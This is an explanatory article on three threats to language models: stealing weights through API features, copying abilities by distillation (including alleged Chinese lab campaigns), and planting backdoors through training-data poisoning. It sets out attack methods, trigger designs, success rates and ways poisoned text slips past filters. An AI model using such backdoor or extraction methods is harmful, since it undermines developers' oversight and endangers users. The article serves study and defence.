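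Both companies had offered a setting called logit bias, which lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep answers to a fixed format. Customers could also see log-probabilities, a form of the scores, for the most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues found that having both features made the attack about ten times cheaper. The two companies responded by limiting queries that used both, which made the attack more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

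A block-list would have been a more complete fix. Customers could still have banned particular tokens but would have lost the finer control some of them relied on. Adding random noise to the scores is less promising. In Khilar's toy model, noise as large as the scores themselves made the recovered weights much less accurate, but the width was still easy to determine. Carlini and colleagues also tried to mislead attackers by padding GPT-2 Small's last layer so that the model's width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768.

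### The first attacks on prediction services

Exact extraction from online services began with much simpler models. By 2016, Amazon, BigML and others trained models on customers' data and answered queries with them, and some services let a model's owner charge other people for predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that someone paying for predictions could copy such a model and stop paying.

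The services returned a precise confidence value with each prediction. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, so an attacker can calculate the sum from that value and solve linear equations for the weights. Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit recogniser on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, took longer, and the larger of two on BigML needed 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. All the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, and they reported the problem to the companies in February 2016.

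The researchers also tested the obvious defence of returning only a label. Their attacks still produced copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. OpenAI's and Google's changes eight years later also made extraction more expensive but not impossible.

### Whole networks, with methods from cryptanalysis

A neural network has many layers, so solving one set of equations isn't enough to recover all its weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the weights like the secret key of a cipher. Cryptanalysts often attack a cipher by feeding it pairs of slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs, and the same idea works on networks that use ReLUs.

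The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off. The change in slope across it reveals that neuron's weights, except for their sign and scale, which take further work to find. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its effect, remove it and start on the second. The three researchers recovered a digit recogniser with 100,000 weights this way in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

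This method works only if the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as input and receives the complete output, calculated to 64-bit precision. Every nonlinear step in the network must also be a ReLU. A commercial language model accepts only tokens, returns less precise results and has components, such as attention, that the method can't handle.

Later papers report attacks on larger networks, but the largest results have important qualifications. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack on an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights, in eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that those experiments assumed the size of each weight was known and recovered only the signs. When other researchers tried to recover both from queries alone,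 they could not get past the third layer.

Liu and colleagues found two reasons for this. Deep in a network, the equations often don't contain enough information to determine every weight, and the attacker can mistake a crease from a later layer for one from the layer under attack. With corrections for both problems, they carried out every step on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. The larger of two such networks had about 25,000 weights, nearly all in the first layer. The copies were accurate to within 0.036% on 73% of possible inputs.

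*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) also reports extracting nearly a million weights from a classifier with four hidden layers that returns only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that a single neuron that is almost always on can block this kind of attack, because the attacker needs to observe it switching off, which becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They suggested inferring that neuron's weights from later layers instead.

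A year later, the same team noted that one step of the 2024 experiments on trained networks had relied on the network's internal states, which a real attacker couldn't see. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, replaced that step and used only labels. Their targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time, although the test inputs were random noise rather than the pictures the networks were trained to classify.

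### Extraction from transformers in 2026

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) extended these methods to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which combines attention with a small network of the older kind. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, they recovered a complete block of just over a million weights. The attack took fewer than one query for every two weights, which was possible because each answer contained 256 numbers. It also worked when the block used 16-bit arithmetic, although the copy's error then rose to as much as 0.8%.

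The block was synthetic and stood alone. Unlike users of any text API, the attackers could feed it any numbers in place of tokens and see the full output vector, which a real model would pass to its next block. Zheng and colleagues also describe work from November 2026 by Lin and others that recovers several layers at once, but from small synthetic models whose internal state was even more exposed. LLaMA 65B has about 60,000 times as many weights as the block that Zheng and colleagues copied.

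These results weaken the idea that the lower layers of a transformer are unrecoverable in principle. The weights of Khilar's toy model stayed hidden because its inputs exercised only a small part of the network. An attacker who can submit arbitrary numbers can exercise much more of it, but customers who can only send text have far less control over what reaches the inner layers.

### What current APIs still reveal

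By autumn 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose customers could still obtain log-probabilities, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). Customers could get them from only a handful of OpenAI's models, and they needed workarounds to do so.

The same paper estimates the resources needed to learn more about the last layer than Carlini and colleagues did. Most models rescale the internal vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places every vector on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who worked out the ellipsoid's exact shape could narrow the unknown table *G* down to a rotation. Khilar shows that no amount of score data can remove that rotation.

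For gpt-3.5-turbo, that would take about 10.8 million sets of scores and cost more than $150,000 at September 2025 prices. The calculation is a bigger problem, because the computing it needs grows with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the calculation for a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used.

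They suggest that, because of this difficulty, a provider could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then check whether a disputed set of scores came from the provider's model. Their 2024 paper proposed a simpler check that would let customers notice when a company had changed a model without telling them.

Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that hiding the scores doesn't fully stop the leak, though they tested only small open models that they ran themselves, not any commercial service. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights, and the attacks of 2026 still work only on models several orders of magnitude smaller.

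Carlini and colleagues asked whether exact extraction is more dangerous to a company than distillation. So far it seems less dangerous, because a stolen last layer can't be used to answer questions without the rest of the model, while a model trained on another model's answers works once it is trained.

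## Copying a model's abilities through ordinary use

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of putting millions of questions to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and training their own models on the answers. The accused companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies do not claim that the companies stole a model file or saw any weights.

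### How distillation works

Distillation involves two models. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses the standard names: the original is the teacher and the copy is the student. The lab making the copy collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and trains the student to give the same ones. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made of the tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, training changes the student's weights to increase this sum:

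*log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)*

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to each token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The sum is higher when the student is more likely to generate the teacher's answer unaided. The sum doesn't include the teacher's weights, so the lab doesn't need them.

In the version of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to all the possible answers, which carry more information than the answer alone. Customers of today's commercial models mostly get only text, so a lab copying one needs more examples to compensate.

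The attack on OpenAI's last layer recovered specific numbers, which were either right or wrong. Distillation instead produces a student model with its own weights, and often a different size and design. The student behaves like the teacher on the kind of material the lab collected, but may behave quite differently on other material. A student trained on a million answers about programming won't pick up much of the teacher's knowledge of law, though that hardly matters to a competitor who wanted a programming model.

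Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models copied without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals, and a lab can leave those out. Filters that run outside the teacher don't carry over at all.

A lab can also collect grades and reasoning from the teacher, not just answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a set of criteria. Such grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favour those that score well. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a student the intermediate steps to learn from as well as the conclusion.

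### What the agencies allege

The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, and they list the models each company used:

- DeepSeek allegedly drew on twelve models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to train its R1 and V3 models, in areas from legal work to creative writing.
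- Moonshot AI allegedly drew on eighteen, and in particular used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.
- Alibaba allegedly used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models at software engineering and customer service.
- MiniMax allegedly copied reasoning and programming skills from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model. It also allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.
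- StepFun allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 for Step 4. Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, as Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, also reports.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there go through intermediaries. The agencies say requests reached the models through the developers' own APIs, through cloud companies, and through resellers whose systems remove information about the original user. Some companies used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Others bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

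The agencies recommend that US developers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. They also recommend that developers share information with one another, with cloud companies and with resellers. Some of the burden of these measures falls on ordinary customers.

### The companies' own counts

US developers had been making similar accusations for months. In February 2026, OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Lawfare compares that figure with Anthropic's count of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic attributed to three companies.

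Later counts are higher. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) gives the new totals Anthropic published for Moonshot and DeepSeek in September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures.

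| Company accused | Models queried | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Claude | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | Claude | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | OpenAI's reasoning models | July 24 and 25, 2026 | 16,000 |

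If these figures are right, DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times everything Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But an exchange isn't necessarily used for training. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) explains that, according to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot allegedly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed the answers off as Kimi's, and also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic made a similar allegation about DeepSeek. Forwarding a request resells Claude, and it becomes distillation only when someone trains on the result. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code for everyday programming, which may breach Anthropic's terms but doesn't by itself copy anything into a model.

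### Problems with the evidence

The advisory contains little of the data behind its claims, and the release dates of models in its list for DeepSeek don't all fit the period it gives. The agencies place the copying "between late 2024 and mid-2025". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29. "Mid-2025" might include early August, but not the end of September.

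A larger problem is that most of the American models on the list came out after the DeepSeek models supposedly trained on this material. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out later, so they can't have contributed to the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, but readers can't tell which model the agencies think benefited from which data.

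Moonshot's list also has some odd entries. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that a lab can query without an account, and GPT-3, which dates from 2020. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, though Nano Banana is a nickname for the same model.

The "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns are weak evidence for the agencies' inference that distillation is central to these companies' work. Scale shows how much a company wanted the data, but doesn't show how much the data improved its models. Billions of tokens are also few compared with the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, though they are plenty for fine-tuning. The agencies' objection about cost is better supported. They object that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data, and DeepSeek's own technical report gives it as the cost of the official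 training run alone.

Anthropic's February account is better evidence that copying took place. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. During that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ordinary customers also try new models, but such a fast and coordinated switch is what one would expect from a lab collecting training data.

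Still, outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. OpenAI's attribution of the July campaign is harder to assess. Johnson notes that the company gave no technical evidence linking a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and that it withheld further details for security reasons.

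A lawsuit might have made more of the evidence public. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that the US companies lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. American developers are also in an awkward position because artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out.

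### What the accused and the sceptics reply

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions for that report. Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about Anthropic's September allegations, 林 reports.

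In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made an earlier version of the charge, accusing Moonshot of copying Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply alongside researchers who called the charge "political" and "reckless". Some pointed to K3's technical innovations, and others argued that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

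Xian's argument counts against the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5's answers. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because fine-tuning comes at the end of training and can take days rather than months. It also assumes that Moonshot could not use Fable 5 before July 1. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft and has no bearing on whether it happened.

Other technology companies worry more about how policymakers will respond to the copying than about the copying itself. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorised data collection. Caixin Global reports that the signatories consider distillation essential for evaluating and improving models. Even Anthropic uses it to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models.

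### How much ability a student gains

To find out how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude, someone would have to train K3 twice, with and without Claude's answers, and compare the results. Only Moonshot could do that. Experiments elsewhere show what distillation can achieve under good conditions.

For its release of R1, DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on data that R1 generated, with R1 as the "teacher". 林 uses this example to explain the technique, which is called distillation. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that, after training on about 800,000 examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a 2024 US mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%. The same Qwen model scored only 47% when trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

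Those 800,000 examples are about a twentieth of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February, so campaigns of that size could plausibly improve a narrow skill a great deal. But DeepSeek had its own model's full reasoning, while a lab copying a closed model usually gets only the final answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, giving some the teacher model's exact reasoning and others a high-level summary. The students with the exact reasoning did better, according to a blog post on OpenAI's findings, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). This supports hiding the reasoning, though it doesn't show that summaries are useless for copying.

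Even supporters of the accusations disagree about how far distillation can take a company. In a remark quoted by Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Alek Dimitriev, a researcher at Anthropic, says "leapfrogging happens through innovation, not distillation", according to *Anthropic caught 3 Chinese labs stealing Claude* in the newsletter GenAI Works. The R1 experiment fits his view, since the student model came close to its teacher without passing it. The evidence supports the claim that distillation helps companies catch up faster, but not that it fully explains any of the accused companies' models.

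### Why blocking it is hard

OpenAI and Google made last-layer theft harder by limiting a few API features. Distillation uses the answers themselves, which are what customers pay for.

A single request rarely reveals that someone is copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any business might send this prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

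Copiers therefore spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's February figures average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer might reach in a few weeks. The September report describes about 5,400 accounts that forwarded nearly 300,000 of Moonshot's customer requests in ten days, or fewer than six a day each. In OpenAI's July case, users averaged four prompts each over two days. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

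Spreading requests across several developers and cloud companies makes detection even harder, because each sees only part of the campaign. This is a good argument for sharing information, the least controversial of the agencies' recommendations. Detection can work but takes time. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1, and by the time it fully stopped the campaign on July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

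### What the defences cost honest users

The agencies' warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. A start-up looks much the same on the day it launches its product. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because copiers often posed as them, so genuine users in these groups now face more obstacles. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Nobody has published how many legitimate customers these detection systems wrongly flag.

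Altering a suspected copier's answers is riskier than banning the account. A company that bans an innocent customer will probably hear about it, but a customer who receives subtly worse answers may never know, and might use them in a financial model or medical software. By the agencies' own account, professional copiers run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect this kind of countermeasure. Ordinary customers have no such testing, so altered answers could harm wrongly suspected customers more than actual copiers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it has not shown how well they work.

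Many developers also hide their models' reasoning, the working text a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how operators in the July campaign got models to reproduce this text where they could read it, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reported that in October researchers disclosed a flaw in how OpenAI's API handled reasoning traces. The flaw exposed text the company normally withholds.

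OpenAI has since made such leaks much rarer. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. If someone edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check for reasoning hidden in the requests a model sends to other software.

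O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, since mistakes often show there first. A customer who sees an agent planning to delete the wrong database has a chance to stop it, but without the reasoning may learn of the plan only afterwards. OpenAI can still monitor the hidden reasoning, but it doesn't know what each customer's agent is supposed to be doing. Hiding the reasoning has the best evidence behind it of the defences in use, but it is also the one that disadvantages every customer, including those nobody suspects of copying the model.

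## Planting a hidden behaviour with 250 training documents

The developer of a large language model has limited control over the text used at the start of training, because much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to the training data to change what the model learns. The developer's own training run then changes the weights accordingly.

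In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of all four sizes they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control some fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

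### Backdoors and triggers

The trigger that sets off a backdoor can be a string of characters that nobody would type by accident, or ordinary text that appears in a particular setting. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so a developer who tests it on everyday questions sees nothing wrong.

A model learns a backdoor the same way it learns everything else. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next token. If the same kind of text always follows a rare string, the model learns the pattern, just as it learns that "sincerely" often follows "Yours" at the end of a letter. Clean documents probably do little to correct the pattern, because they don't contain the string.

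After training, the attacker still has to get the trigger into the model's input. Anthropic gives the example of a trigger on a website that makes a model unusable whenever it retrieves the page. This step resembles prompt injection, except that the trigger doesn't need any persuasive text to work.

### The experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

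The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. This is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. Many worse behaviours, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a model's output consists of tokens that the model itself considered unlikely:

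*perplexity = exp(−[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)] / n)*

Here *p(yᵢ)* is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Each model continued 300 test passages, with and without the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50.

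The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. With 250, the trigger raised the finished models' perplexity by more than 200, and the smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor and showed the weakest effect. With 500, the attack succeeded earlier in training. Anthropic's charts show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so a total of 100 may have been only slightly too few.

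In the main runs, bigger models also received more clean text, so their faster learning could have hidden any effect of diluting the poisoned documents. The runs with half and double the data help rule this out. Models of the same size began producing gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents, even with four times as much clean text.

### Why a constant number matters

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack still worked on the largest model, although the poisoned share was lower by a factor of almost 22.

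In earlier experiments, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this gibberish attack in 2024, let the attacker control 0.1% of the data. The last column shows how many documents of the same average length that would be.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
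| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

If attackers need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, adding more data doesn't make their work harder or the largest models safer. It may even help attackers, because a developer who gathers more of the web takes in more pages that strangers can edit.

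Other experiments in the study support the same conclusion. In one, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced the switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The team fitted a formula to these results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so they call it "near-constant". Other formulas might fit as well.

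The rule doesn't apply to every kind of harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on clean text and found that the damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share, *Cεᵃ*, where *ε* is the share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its training. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore still has to corrupt a certain share of its training data.

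### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that planting it with 250 documents doesn't prove that the same number could make a frontier model leak data. The largest model tested had only 13 billion weights, a fifth as many as LLaMA 65B from 2023, and the models were trained on 20 tokens per weight, far fewer than many developers now use. There is no known public test of the 250-document result on a larger model.

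A commercial model also gets a good deal of training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive it, but they did test other backdoors. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. Further training on clean examples eventually brought the success rate close to zero for a fine-tuned Llama model that had obeyed harmful requests after a trigger.

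They also tried a stand-in for safety training, teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and the same approach almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour directly. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target it so precisely, although ordinary safety training does target one broad class of bad behaviour, complying with harmful requests.

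Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that the evidence for clean training as a remedy was preliminary. He wants developers to treat data as manufacturers treat parts from suppliers, with more checks on its origin and stronger tests afterwards.

### Planting something more complex

A year later, two of the researchers from the 250-document study, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, helped to test a much more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

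With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of the three sizes. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of test prompts, even though the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Document length doesn't explain the gap between these results and those of the gibberish attack. These documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained much less text than 250 of the earlier ones, but 2,500 of them contained more poisoned text than the gibberish attack used.

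Poisoning 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents for the largest model, was far more effective. When the trigger was text that an agent normally encounters in its work, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and in a single attempt about 51% of the time. A rare string that someone would have to put in front of the agent worked on only 10.5% of prompts, also with 32 attempts each. Later training barely weakened the more successful backdoor, which worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean fine-tuning.

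It's unclear whether the required number of documents stays constant across model sizes for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs in the same study sometimes differed widely.

The evidence about fine-tuning is better. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden use of a tool in a model with 4 billion weights. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset, but this backdoor needed roughly ten times as many as the switch to German had in GPT-3.5-turbo. The models and training methods also differed,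 so the complexity of the behaviour may explain only part of the gap.

Further ordinary training seems to weaken agent backdoors without reliably removing them. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a standard backdoor from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not reduce it further.

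The evidence on how model size affects these attacks is mixed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success with the ordinary trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite when they taught models to favour one carmaker over its rival. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million weights but less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. However, a slight preference is very different from a fixed command, and neither study used models large enough to settle what would happen in frontier models.

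### Getting past the filters

All these experiments started with the poisoned documents already in the training data. An outside attacker has to get them there, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of documents required. Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web because it is repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language.

Graf and colleagues used archived pages to simulate how an outsider with no access to a developer's systems could plant text in its training data. They estimated that each attempt to plant text on a page had about a 0.13% chance of getting that text into the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need around 190,000 attempts to get 250 passages through, which the researchers think automation makes feasible. However, their passages averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less text than the documents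 in the original experiment. The estimate also depends on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. Of the pages whose planted text reached this stage, 5.5% got through, compared with 7.2% of similar pages without it. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, so it might well have stopped the 250-document attack, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

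Filters designed to find unusual examples haven't done much better. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal, relevant training material. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports poisoning that survived defences applied to the data.

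These results weaken one of Anthropic's reasons for publishing the 250-document study. The company argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. That advantage is small if inspecting the data misses the poison. Inspecting the finished model is a separate defence, which has had some successes but also has some proven limits.

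Hu and colleagues think controlling what an agent does is more practical. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run the command, and ordinary software can block the command, confine it to an isolated environment or ask a person before running it. The same controls can be used after a prompt injection.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that attackers have poisoned deployed models. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats one well-known case, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, as an example of data poisoning, because abusive messages from users led it to post offensive tweets. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. A backdoor would be much harder to spot than Tay's tweets, which were public and needed no trigger, so people noticed them almost at once.

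TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make the models useless by corrupting their training data. A few hundred documents are unlikely to cause such general damage if the results from Halder and colleagues hold for commercial models.

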